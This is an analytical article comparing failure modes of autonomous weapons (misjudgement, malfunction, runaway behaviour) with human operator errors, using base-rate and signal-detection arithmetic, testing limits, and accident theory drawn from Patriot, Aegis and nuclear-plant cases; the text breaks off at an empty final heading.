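# How autonomous weapons fail, compared with the errors of human operators

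## What autonomous weapons are and how they and their operators fail

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Israel had one by the early 1990s, the Harpy, a drone that finds enemy radars by their emissions and destroys them. Newer weapons carry software trained on images to recognise targets such as tanks and trucks, and both Russia and Ukraine now fly cheap drones with such software. Advocates expect these weapons to kill fewer of the wrong people than soldiers do, while critics expect new kinds of disaster. Both views have to be judged against the record of human operators, who also bomb the wrong building, act on old information, panic, and sometimes commit murder.

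Governments have not agreed on how to regulate autonomous weapons. They have discussed the subject for more than a decade under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In November 2026 the treaty's members gave a group of government experts two years to draft an international instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding, as A News reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

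### Where autonomy begins

The U.S. Department of Defense's directive on these weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as any system that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version had "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the removal of "human". The change makes little difference, since the Department's glossary defines an operator as a person.

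Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what it means to "select" a target. The Department classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets, or a "specific target group", that an operator has chosen. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group. A weapon released to hunt any tank of a particular model is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific target group. A homing missile that locks on after launch is still semi-autonomous, provided its users follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on.

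The boundary quickly becomes unclear in use. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is no longer clear that a person selected them, and the Directive does not resolve the question. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the Directive within 90 days, which gives the Pentagon a chance to resolve it.

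*Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, a 2026 position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), shares the core of the American definition and adds that the user cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. This is because the weapon strikes when its sensor readings match a generalized "target profile", such as a pattern of heat, shape, speed or movement, rather than a specific vehicle or person. An operator who does not know what the target is cannot notice that it is the wrong one.

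A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, even if it flies itself for hours, because a person still picks the target and fires. Decision-support software, which proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve, is not one either. According to Outlook India (2026), the Israeli military describes its data-processing tools in roughly these terms. It says the tools help assemble intelligence, while analysts identify targets, officers approve them and commanders decide whether to strike.

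Some weapons are hard to classify as either autonomous or human-operated. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to Outlook India's summary of a *New York Times* investigation, operators directed the drone to the station, and software on board then picked the exact object to hit, apparently the propane tanks. The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, specialists and recovered wreckage, and Russia has not publicly confirmed this account. Whether a person selected the target depends on whether the station or the tanks count as the target.

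### Human in, on and out of the loop

Writers usually classify autonomous weapons by what a person can still do once the weapon is running. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) sets out the three standard levels.

With a human in the loop, the machine must wait for a person to approve each attack. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, reportedly works this way in the field. It can recognise and track targets by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to engage.

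A weapon with a human on the loop attacks unless a person interrupts it. For example, the computer of a Patriot air-defence battery in automatic mode identifies an incoming missile and launches an interceptor, but the crew can override it. When the human is out of the loop, nobody can supervise the weapon and intervene in time. The Harpy, for example, searches for radars after launch and attacks what it finds.

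These labels describe how a weapon is used more than the weapon itself. Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator *on* the loop. Just Security points out that the drone can carry out the whole mission alone, though its users reportedly choose not to let it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) notes that a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds something to hit) may switch between human-authorised and machine-executed attack depending on the mission.

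Even a fixed installation can be hard to classify by its degree of human control. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) classifies the Phalanx, a gun that defends US Navy ships, as a weapon with humans "out of the loop", on the grounds that no human can keep pace with it. Yet a crew can switch such a gun off, and the Department of Defense has a separate category, "operator-supervised", for autonomous weapons whose operators can end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. So a person supervising a weapon, or "on the loop", is a safeguard only if they have time to notice a problem, identify it and act. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts that John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who helped the US Army study the Patriot's accidents, concluded that people are very poor at this sort of monitoring.

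### Precision and discrimination

Precision is how reliably a weapon hits its aim point. Discrimination is how reliably a weapon, or its user, attacks only lawful targets, which the law of armed conflict requires under the name of distinction. Suppose an officer enters the coordinates of a house that a militia left last week, and a family has since moved in. If the missile hits those coordinates, the strike is precise but fails at discrimination, and better guidance would not have prevented the error. Much discussion of "precise" autonomous weapons treats precision as if it were discrimination. An autonomous weapon has to be good at both, because it chooses the aim point as well as reaching it.

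Errors of discrimination are either false positives, in which the weapon or its operator takes a non-target for a target, or false negatives, in which they miss a real target. How much trouble false positives cause depends on the base rate, the share of real targets among all the objects examined. The base rate was extremely low for Patriot crews in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, because almost everything in the sky was friendly. Brookings, citing a Pentagon advisory panel, reports that the first 30 days of combat saw nine ballistic missile attacks for the crews to counter and 41,000 aircraft sorties.

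### How machines fail

A machine misjudges when it works as designed but reaches a wrong conclusion about a target or situation. The most common form is misclassification, or putting an object in the wrong category. A frequent cause is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which engineers trained the system and those in which it is used. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. In a subtler example, developers train a system on many landscapes but test and tune it only in temperate Europe, so they don't notice that the tuning has made it less accurate in the tropics. A machine can also recognise an object correctly but misinterpret the situation, as when their hypothetical border-patrol system mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire.

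A malfunction is a departure from the intended design caused by a fault in hardware, software or communications, such as a dead sensor or a coding error. Engineers can fix a malfunction by restoring the weapon to its design, but this doesn't fix a misjudgement, because a weapon that misjudges is already working as designed. The Department of Defense defines "failure" to include both, along with human error, jamming, decoys, cyber-attack and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". That definition is sensible for an office trying to limit total risk, but it is too broad for a comparison with human operators. Enemy action, for example, can cause a misjudgement, as when a decoy fools a working sensor, or a malfunction, as when an intruder corrupts the software.

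Runaway behaviour is wrong action that starts with a misjudgement or malfunction and continues or repeats because nothing stops it in time. In the extreme case that Scharre describes, a weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. Other weapons of the same type may do the same. This would be a correlated failure, in which many units make the same error at once because they share software or data. A mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces is called fratricide, and Scharre thinks autonomous weapons could cause it on a mass scale. To prevent runaway behaviour, the Department requires weapons to be designed to finish an attack within the time and area that the commander intended, and otherwise to break off or ask an operator before continuing.

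### How people fail

Misidentification is the human failure most similar to the machine's. An operator mistakes a civilian for a fighter, for example because the image is blurred or the report is out of date. A procedural lapse occurs when someone skips a step or does it incorrectly, as when a crew fires without making a required check. Failure under stress comes from fear, exhaustion or overload, and the same crew might have decided correctly in calmer conditions.

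Deliberate violation, the last kind, is a choice to attack people whom the law protects. Machines have no equivalent failure. The Department's measure of failure, "unintended engagement", does not count it, because the term covers only force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. An autonomous weapon can carry out such an attack exactly as its operators intended. If the operators who sent the drone to Zaporizhzhia wanted to burn down a gas station, the software that found the propane tanks made no error, and the operators are at fault.

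Many accidents involve both machine and human error. On 22 March 2003 a Patriot crew in Iraq shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both men aboard. The computer had classified the jet as an incoming missile, the electronic identification that should have marked it as friendly failed, the battery's communications equipment was still in transit, and the crew acted on the computer's recommendation. Another Patriot operator in the same war approved a launch against a US Navy jet without independently examining the information he had. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence "automation bias". Anyone comparing the number of machine and human errors has to decide how to classify such deaths.

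The table sets the failures side by side. Its entries are tendencies, and a particular weapon or unit may depart from them.

| Failure | Cause | Speed | Spread to other units | Detectability | Means of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine: misjudgement | Unfamiliar conditions, decoys, gaps in training data | Immediate, at machine speed | Wide: every unit with the same software shares the weakness | Poor: nothing has broken, so there may be no warning | New data and retraining; narrower limits on use |
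| Machine: malfunction | Fault in hardware, software or communications | Sudden or gradual | Narrow for a broken part, wide for a coding error | Better, if the fault triggers an alarm | Repair, software patch, backup system |
| Machine: runaway behaviour | Misjudgement or malfunction that nobody can interrupt in time | Repeats as fast as the weapon can attack | Wide if units share software or data | Obvious from the damage, often too late | Cut-off; limits on time, area and ammunition |
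| Human: misidentification | Poor view, stale information, false expectation | Seconds to days | Usually one crew; more if they share bad intelligence | Fair: a colleague may object | Second opinion, fresher information, training |
| Human: procedural lapse | Skipped check, unclear rule, missing equipment | Any stage of an attack | One crew, or a whole force if the procedure is bad | Good where units keep records | Supervision, better procedure |
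| Human: failure under stress | Fear, fatigue, overload | Seconds | Mostly local, though panic can spread | Fair: comrades may notice the strain | Rest, rotation, more time to decide |
| Human: deliberate violation | Hatred, revenge, unlawful orders | A moment, or a long campaign | Through orders and example | Poor if comrades keep silent | Refusal by others, discipline, prosecution |

The machine entries look worst under spread because a thousand drones may run the same software, whereas soldiers each judge what they see for themselves. Soldiers are not fully independent either. In 2003 the Patriot batteries all went to Iraq on the same mistaken assumption that they would face heavy missile attack. Shared software also makes errors easier to fix, since engineers can send a corrected program to every drone faster than anyone could retrain an army. For weapons that need senior approval, the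 Department wants proof before fielding that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to fix behaviour that comes to light in operations.

Detecting failures depends on monitoring. The same approval process requires a monitoring regime, but practice may fall short of this. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the watchdog of the US Congress, published a survey of ten officials involved in building ten military AI weapons and tools. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (KJZZ, 2026) reports that three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. Harm done by people may also go unreported. *Warfare* cites research suggesting that up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report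 a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

Advocates of autonomous weapons claim that machines will discriminate better than frightened and tired people. *Warfare* quotes Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who said in 2005, "They don't get hungry. They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders." The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since then that such weapons could reduce civilian casualties.

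The opposing claim is that machines fail less often, but in ways that are harder to foresee and contain. Scharre grants that an autonomous system may well outperform people in normal conditions, but expects it to fail badly in situations its programming can't handle, with no one in a position to stop it. Both claims could be true of the same weapon, because one is about how often it errs and the other is about how much damage its errors do.

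## How error rates, base rates and shared faults enter the comparison

A claim that machines err less often than people is hard to test without knowing which errors are counted and how common real targets are where the weapon is used. A weapon can attack the wrong things or overlook real targets, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. The same weapon can be right in nearly all its attacks where real targets are common and wrong in half of them where they are rare.

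### False alarms, misses and the threshold

A decision about a possible target has four outcomes: a hit (recognising a real target), a miss or false negative (failing to recognise one), a false alarm or false positive (mistaking a non-target for a target), and a correct rejection (leaving a non-target alone). Psychologists apply this scheme to people, and engineers apply it to sensors. Hanover College's teaching page *Signal Detection Theory* gives the radar operator of the Second World War as the classic human example. He had to judge whether a faint mark on a round screen was an aircraft or noise.

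Two numbers summarise such a judge, human or machine. The detection rate is the share of real targets that it flags as targets, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-targets that it flags. Both depend on the threshold, which is how much evidence the judge requires before flagging something. Recognition software typically scores each object on how closely it resembles, say, a tank, and its developers choose the score at which the weapon may attack. If they lower that score, the weapon misses fewer tanks but attacks more tractors by mistake. Soldiers have thresholds too, though these can't be looked up. A sentry whose officers have warned him about car bombs may fire on a speeding car that he would have let through the day before. He then stops more bombers but also kills more harmless drivers.

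*Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) models a flying munition that searches an area by itself and can attack only once. It defines "false targets" as objects that the munition's software could mistake for real ones. The paper assumes that a sensor threshold that catches 80% of real targets also flags about 4% of false ones. A threshold that catches 90% flags about 8% of false targets, and one that catches 99% flags about half. Changing the threshold therefore reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, designers need a better sensor or better software, or a different speed, altitude or angle of view.

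They then place one real target among an average of 25 false ones. The weapon has its best chance of attacking the real target when its threshold catches about 72% of the targets it meets. At that setting it attacks the real target in about 54% of missions and a false one in about 32%. If its users will tolerate false attacks in only 20% of missions, they have to raise the threshold, which lowers the success rate to 48%. In a hundred missions, this means five or six fewer successes and about twelve fewer false attacks. A threshold low enough to catch 90% of targets works badly even in purely military terms, because the weapon often spends its one warhead before it reaches the real target. Their formulas give a success rate of only 38% at that setting, with false attacks in 61% of missions.

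A low false-positive rate therefore says little without the detection rate beside it. An operator who never fires has a false-positive rate of zero.

Militaries may be able to set a higher threshold for firing with machines than with soldiers. Brookings describes a proposal by the analyst Larry Lewis that militaries accept more risk to their autonomous systems, so that a machine under apparent threat can wait or move closer for a better look, where a frightened soldier might shoot. A machine that can wait can be set to require more evidence before firing, and moving closer gives it better evidence. Remotely piloted drones have the same advantage, however, so this is a reason to keep people out of danger but not necessarily to remove them from the decision to fire.

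### How the base rate changes the result

Even someone who knows both error rates cannot say what share of a weapon's attacks will be wrong without also knowing the base rate. Let s be the detection rate, f the false-positive rate and b the base rate. The share of flagged objects that are real targets is then:

s·b / (s·b + f·(1−b))

The numerator is the share of everything examined that the judge correctly flags as a target. The denominator adds the share that it wrongly flags. When targets are rare, b is small and 1−b is close to 1, so even a small f can produce more false flags than true ones.

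The table shows this calculation for an imaginary machine and an imaginary person who each examine 10,000 objects. All its numbers are invented. The machine has s = 0.90 and f = 0.05, and the person has s = 0.80 and f = 0.10.

| Who decides | Base rate | Real targets flagged | Non-targets flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.5 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| Person | 0.5 | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |
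| Machine | 0.05 | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| Person | 0.05 | 400 | 950 | 30% |

The machine beats the person in both settings. But the person is right more often where targets are plentiful (89% of the time) than the machine is where they are rare (49%). A defence ministry that compared a machine's record in a tank battle with soldiers' record at city checkpoints would mostly be measuring the difference between the two settings. The example also keeps s and f fixed when the setting changes, but measured recognition rates show that in practice they change too.

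The Patriot batteries in Iraq are an extreme real case of a low base rate, with nine missile attacks among 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board (2005), the Pentagon advisory panel that reviewed their performance, counted about 60 firing units, so the possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions. The batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, the Tornado and the Navy jet, which is roughly one wrongful engagement per million possible observations, or fewer. But those two were 18% of the eleven engagements, and the other nine were against missiles.

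Two of the Board's proposed remedies would change different terms in the formula. It wanted the military to repair the electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft, which would lower f. It also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft. These keep friendly aircraft away from the places where a battery might fire, which raises the base rate among the objects the crew has to judge without improving the computer or the crew.

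Limits on where a weapon may search can have the same effect. In another scenario that Kish and colleagues model, the munition spirals outward from a target's last reported position. The real target is probably near the centre, while false targets lie everywhere, so the base rate falls as the weapon flies outward. If the threshold is fixed and the search area is much too large, the weapon attacks the real target in about 62% of missions and a false one in about 38%. Capping false attacks at 20% cuts the success rate to about 6%. If the munition can instead vary its threshold and switch its sensor off beyond a certain distance, it succeeds far more often under the same cap. A commander who knows roughly where the enemy is can therefore prevent many wrongful attacks without better software.

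### The volume effect

A weapon with a lower error rate can still make more errors if it makes more decisions. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, calculates false attacks per square kilometre by multiplying the density of objects the weapon could mistake for targets by the probability that it attacks such an object when it encounters one. Multiplying the result by the area searched gives the expected number of false attacks for a weapon that can keep firing. The density depends on the landscape and the target, so Jacques expects far fewer false attacks from a weapon searching for a Scud missile launcher in the desert than from one searching for a command van around a highway intersection.

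Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a team of analysts examines 1,000 non-targets a week and wrongly flags 10% of them, or 100. Software with a false-positive rate of 5% that examines 5,000 non-targets in the same week will wrongly flag 250, or 2.5 times as many, even though its error rate is half the analysts' rate.

Whether this makes the software worse depends on how people use it. If it detects real targets at the same rate as the analysts, and the larger search contains the same proportion of real targets, it makes half as many wrongful flags for each real target it finds. A commander who needs to destroy ten launchers and then stops would endanger fewer bystanders by using the software, but one who attacks everything it flags would endanger more. The wider search may also reach areas where targets are scarcer, which would lower the base rate. A fair comparison therefore needs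 both the error rate per decision and the total number of errors.

Commanders also have military reasons to care about false attacks. Jacques calls their rate the most critical factor in the success of wide-area search munitions. A single-use weapon might search 50 square kilometres for one target, recognise it in 80% of encounters, and destroy it in 80% of attacks on it. At 0.01 false attacks per square kilometre, his formula gives this weapon a success rate of about 50%. At 0.1, the success rate falls to about 13%, because the weapon has usually been used up in a false attack before it finds its target. A drone that carries many missiles loses only one in a false attack, so its users have less of this incentive to be careful.

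### Independent errors and shared faults

Averages also don't show how errors are distributed. A group of 100 operators, each with an independent 2% chance of making an error on a given day, averages two errors a day. So does a group of 100 identical weapons with a single shared fault, if there is a 2% chance each day of conditions that trigger it in all of them. At least one operator errs on about 87% of days, but ten or more err on the same day only about once in 80 years. The weapons make no errors on 98% of days, but all 100 err on the same day about once every 50 days.

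An observer who watched both groups for a month would more likely than not see errors by the human operators and none by the autonomous weapons. Short records therefore tend to make weapons that share a rare fault look safer than they are. If harm depends only on the total number of wrongful attacks, the two groups are equally harmful in the long run. But a hundred wrongful attacks in one day could start a war or overwhelm hospitals that could cope with two a day. A disaster on that scale is also hard to miss, and engineers can correct the shared fault once they find it, while the operators' scattered errors may continue for years. The number of wrongful attacks before the fault is corrected depends on the time to corrective action, which accident theory deals with.

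Scharre bases much of his warning about correlated failure on this difference. He writes that people "tend to be idiosyncratic", whereas militaries have to consider the damage that all the weapons of one type could do together. His clearest example involves piloted aircraft. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line and all suffered a total computer failure from the same cause. Testing had not revealed what crossing the line would do to the software. Programs this large always contain errors. Scharre reports that rigorous testing has in some cases reduced them to between 0.1 and 0.5 per thousand lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at those rates it would contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors. Most would presumably be harmless, but any dangerous one would be in every aircraft running that version.

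The two imaginary groups are extremes, and real errors lie between them. Jacques shows how errors can be linked even when the software has no fault that guarantees a wrong answer. In his example, a munition meets three kinds of non-target:

- 60% are of a kind that it mistakes for a target 5% of the time.
- 10% are of a kind that it mistakes 10% of the time.
- 30% are of a confusing kind that it mistakes 20% of the time.

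A munition has a 10% chance of falsely reporting a non-target of unknown kind as a target. If one munition has already misreported a particular non-target, the probability that the object is of the confusing kind rises from 30% to 60%. The chance that a second munition will also misreport it then rises to 14.5%.

A second opinion is a weaker safeguard when it tends to be wrong in the same cases as the first. If two munitions each have a 10% chance of misreporting an object and their errors are independent, both will misreport it 1% of the time. In Jacques's example, where the errors are correlated, the figure is 1.45%, and he expects high correlation when munitions fly the same path in the same direction. He recommends sending them past the object at different angles or some distance apart, so that they don't get the same misleading view. Likewise, a person who looks at the image that fooled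 the software may be fooled too, whereas a scout on the ground has separate evidence.

Two judges who must agree will also miss more real targets than one would. Jacques simulates pairs of munitions that attack only if both identify the target, and treats their errors as independent. The rule raises mission success from about 14% to 38% when false attacks are common and warheads weak, but lowers it from 72% to 70% when false attacks are rare and warheads reliable.

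Training can also link people's errors. The Defense Science Board found that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the system's software, which gave separate crews the same weakness. A false intelligence report can do the same. If half of each operator's 2% risk in the example above came from a report that all 100 had received and believed, the chance of all of them erring together would be about 1% each day, half the chance for the weapons. Orders can link people's errors even more tightly, although a soldier who sees children in the courtyard can refuse to fire, or at least report what he sees. The size of the machines' disadvantage depends on how many people in a real force would notice and object, which cannot be calculated.

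### How many tests would prove a weapon reliable

Rare errors are difficult to rule out by testing. Suppose a weapon fails once in every 1,000 uses on average. Its chance of passing n trials in a row is 0.999^n, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 trials. Testers who see no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If they see one failure, they need about 4,700 trials in all for the same claim.

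Testers can estimate how many failure-free trials they need by dividing three by the failure rate they want to rule out. Ruling out a rate of 2% takes about 150 trials. Ruling out one in a million, roughly the scale of the Patriot's wrongful engagements per observation, takes three million. No military will fire that many missiles, but engineers can run some tests without a launch. They can carry a seeker over varied terrain on an aircraft and record what it would have attacked, as Jacques suggests for measuring error rates. They can also run recorded images through the software, which allows far more trials.

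The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that their conditions resemble those of actual use. These assumptions are dangerous when systems share a fault. The F-22s could have flown 3,000 perfect sorties over the continental United States without revealing a fault that only crossing the date line triggers. Similarly, 3,000 images of tanks taken on one sunny afternoon contain much less information than 3,000 taken in varied conditions.

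Learned software adds to the difficulty because its developers do not write its decision rules. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the American policy group ARI, states that performance outside training conditions "degrades unpredictably and without warning". Tests under training conditions cannot show how steep the decline will be. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher quoted by Brookings, argues that the battlefield will always vary more than the limited data developers use to build and verify such systems.

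An enemy makes failures more likely by looking for the conditions that cause them. Testers may sample weather and terrain at random, but an opponent who discovers that a certain paint scheme fools the software will paint every vehicle that way. Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, writes that operators find it increasingly hard to predict how a system will perform against an adversary who adapts. He recommends rigorous testing and more simulation and experiment in fast-changing, disorderly settings. This would let testers cover more conditions, though a simulation can include only the tricks its designers have thought of.

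Some failures reach the battlefield even after testing has revealed them. The Defense Science Board noted that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many training exercises before it performed poorly in Iraq. The panel was "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix.

Human error rates are also uncertain. Armies do not demand 3,000 clean trials of a human crew, and a soldier's behaviour on a range, where nobody shoots back, is an imperfect guide to what he will do in combat. But people change slowly, so the record of past crews is some guide to how future crews will perform. A software update can change a whole fleet's behaviour overnight, and strictly speaking, 3,000 clean trials of the old version then prove nothing about the new one. Developers can rerun recorded tests in hours, but they would have to repeat the live trials.

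## What accident theory says about malfunction and runaway behaviour

Since testing can't rule out every fault, the harm an autonomous weapon does also depends on how long it keeps operating after it fails. Accident researchers have studied this problem in reactors, aircraft and warships. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, applied their work to these weapons in his 2016 report.

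### How much damage a failing weapon can do

According to Scharre, operators have effective control of an autonomous machine if they can predict how it will behave, including when it will fail, and can correct it when it misbehaves. He defines a failure as a loss of effective control, meaning that the machine no longer does what its operator intends. This definition covers misjudgements as well as malfunctions.

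The risk of a failure depends on its probability and its consequences. The consequences depend partly on the machine's inherent hazard, which is the harm it could do by performing its task wrongly in a given place. A self-driving car is more hazardous than a toaster, and more hazardous in a crowded street than on a closed track. The consequences also depend on how long the failure lasts before someone corrects it. Hazard and time together determine the damage potential, which is the damage the machine could do before it stops by itself or a person intervenes.

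Scharre gives no formula, but a simple product captures the idea. Let h be the harm from one wrongful attack, r the number of wrongful attacks per minute, t the minutes until someone stops the weapon, and m the number of shots it carries. Then:

damage potential = h × min(r·t, m)

A runaway weapon does harm at a steady rate until someone stops it or it runs out of ammunition. If several weapons share the same fault, their potential damage adds up.

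One of his hypothetical weapons is a drone that hunts enemy radars. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it carries eight missiles and a fault makes it mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, finding a new one every two minutes. With a human in the loop, the drone sends its operator an image of each target and waits for approval. If the operator mistakenly approves one attack, the drone destroys one friendly radar, and the operator can refuse the next request after learning of the mistake. With a human on the loop, the drone attacks without waiting, and an operator who needs four minutes to notice and stop it loses two radars. With the human out of the loop, the drone destroys eight.

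The sensor and the software are the same in all three cases. Scharre concedes that people may not discover a failure until it has already done harm, so human supervisors are more reliable at limiting damage than at preventing it. If a weapon acts fast enough, they can fail to limit it too. If the same drone found a radar every ten seconds, it would fire all its missiles in 80 seconds, and a supervisor who needed four minutes to intervene would be too late to stop any of them. Scharre compares this to giving an inattentive passenger the steering wheel of a self-driving car at highway speed, which he calls "merely the illusion of control".

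The longer a weapon searches, the more likely it also is to meet something it could wrongly attack. The HARM, an American missile that pilots fire at a known or likely radar, flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, over 30 times as long. If both had the same recognition fault, the Harpy would have many more chances to find a wrong target, though each weapon can hit only one. An operator who learns of the fault can stop launching either weapon but may be unable to recall Harpies already in the air.

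### The runaway gun

In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Scharre explains the danger of runaway behaviour with the example of a machine gun. When the gunner releases the trigger, a part called the sear catches the moving mechanism and stops the firing. If the sear wears down too far, the gun keeps firing until its ammunition runs out or someone breaks the ammunition belt, and the gunner has to keep it pointed in a safe direction until then. At Scharre's outpost in Afghanistan, a light machine gun began firing uncontrollably after a soldier started to take it apart without unloading it. Bullets flew across the outpost until someone broke the belt, but nobody died.

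A runaway gun fires wherever it happens to point, whereas a runaway autonomous weapon would aim at one wrong target after another. Common Dreams' *Humanity's Final Arms Race* (2021), an opinion article, points out that an AI weapon need not be defective to behave like a runaway gun.

However, the article goes too far in claiming that autonomous weapons by definition have nobody who could stop them, as a gunner can stop a runaway machine gun by breaking its ammunition belt. A ship's crew, for example, can switch off a Phalanx gun. The comparison fits weapons with the human out of the loop and those that fire faster than their supervisors can react.

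### Why Perrow expects accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have catastrophic accidents however hard people try to run them safely. He called these "normal accidents". They happen in systems with two properties. One is complex interaction, in which parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. The other is tight coupling, in which one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in.

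The textbook case, which Scharre retells from Perrow, is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off the pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then opened to release pressure, as designed, but stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators, in a control room with about 2,000 alarms, needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one.

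Engineers could have prevented any one of these failures, but parts can fail in far too many combinations to test one by one. A machine with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs that might fail together and nearly four million groups of four. Safety devices, such as the relief valve that drained the reactor's cooling water, add to the number.

According to Perrow's theory, autonomous weapons will have accidents too, and removing people from the loop will make those accidents worse. Scharre compares the person in the loop to a circuit breaker, because someone who decides on each attack separately can keep one mistake from leading to the next. Without that person, the system is more tightly coupled. Scharre expects failures to be rare but inevitable over time, because even a very low failure rate produces accidents over enough encounters.

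"Inevitable over a long enough period" is a weak prediction, though. No safe record, however long, could refute it, and a commander cannot use it to predict when an accident will happen, or even whether one will happen while the weapon is in service. It also applies to complex weapons with crews, such as the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Only the argument about coupling, which concerns how far an accident spreads once it has begun, applies specifically to autonomous weapons.

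### Organisations that rarely have accidents

Some organisations have run dangerous, complex systems for decades with very few accidents. Researchers call them high-reliability organisations. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military software accidents, research on them stresses deference to expertise, learning from failures, and a structure that lets authority move up or down the chain of command as the situation requires.

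The US Navy's submarine force, for example, lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. After the last of these, the USS *Thresher*, the Navy began to inspect and test every safety-critical component throughout a submarine's life. It has since lost one submarine, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which it had not certified under the new programme.

Among weapons, the usual example is Aegis, the computer system that links the radar and missiles on more than 80 US Navy warships. Its most automatic mode, Auto-Special, fires at any threat that meets set criteria unless someone intervenes. According to *Army of None*, the ship's officers and senior sailors draft those criteria months before they sail, and only the captain can authorise their use. When the ship reaches its area of operations, the crew tests whether anything there would set off the weapons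 by mistake. During the test, the firing key is turned off or removed, which cuts the power needed to launch a missile.

Scharre watched a crew at the Navy's Aegis training centre fight a simulated engagement in Auto-Special mode. An officer turned the key on only when the commander ordered it and turned it off as soon as the missile had launched. In the last run, the crew also destroyed their own missile in flight. These habits let the crew take corrective action within seconds.

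The Navy learned this caution from a disaster in 1988, when the crew of an Aegis cruiser, the USS *Vincennes*, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Scharre blames human error and thinks more automation might have helped, because the airliner was flying a commercial route and transmitting its identification. In the nearly thirty years between the shootdown and his book, no Aegis ship had a similar accident.

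Other forces may not be able to match this record. John Hawley, the psychologist who studied the Patriot, told Scharre that Aegis crews use their system daily at sea and get constant feedback. He said Patriot crews train in a "sham environment" that is much less demanding than combat. The Army also judges Patriot commanders by how many trained crews they keep ready, which discourages commanders from making the training harder. A drone unit that leaves its weapons in storage until a war begins would get even less practice.

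The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. He expected high-reliability research to explain why none had ever gone off by accident, but he found a "long series of close calls" and concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. In 1980, for example, a faulty computer chip produced a warning of 2,200 incoming Soviet missiles, and officers discovered the error just before the president's adviser was going to tell him. The close calls support Perrow's view that faults keep recurring, but most ended harmlessly because people had time to check the machine's output, a protection that an unsupervised autonomous weapon would lack.

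Research on high reliability suggests that militaries could use autonomous weapons with few accidents if experienced crews tested them constantly and stayed ready to stop them. It gives much less support to weapons that work alone. Scharre asked Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the Aegis training centre, what he thought of switching a ship to Auto-Special and having everyone leave. Galluch hesitated, then recommended gradual testing and predicted "a Vincennes-like response" when the military first used such a weapon. So even an officer from Aegis, the standard example of high reliability, expects early accidents. Unlike Perrow, he thinks a military could learn to make them rare.

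*Machine Failing* criticises the scope of both theories as scholars have applied them to military software, and looks for the causes of accidents in how armed forces buy systems and develop their software. In 2003, for example, Patriot crews could choose among a handful of modes, but designers had written the rules for those modes years earlier. Even vigilant crews couldn't have rewritten those rules for Iraq, the way an Aegis crew could rewrite its own for the Persian Gulf.

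### Faults and lost links

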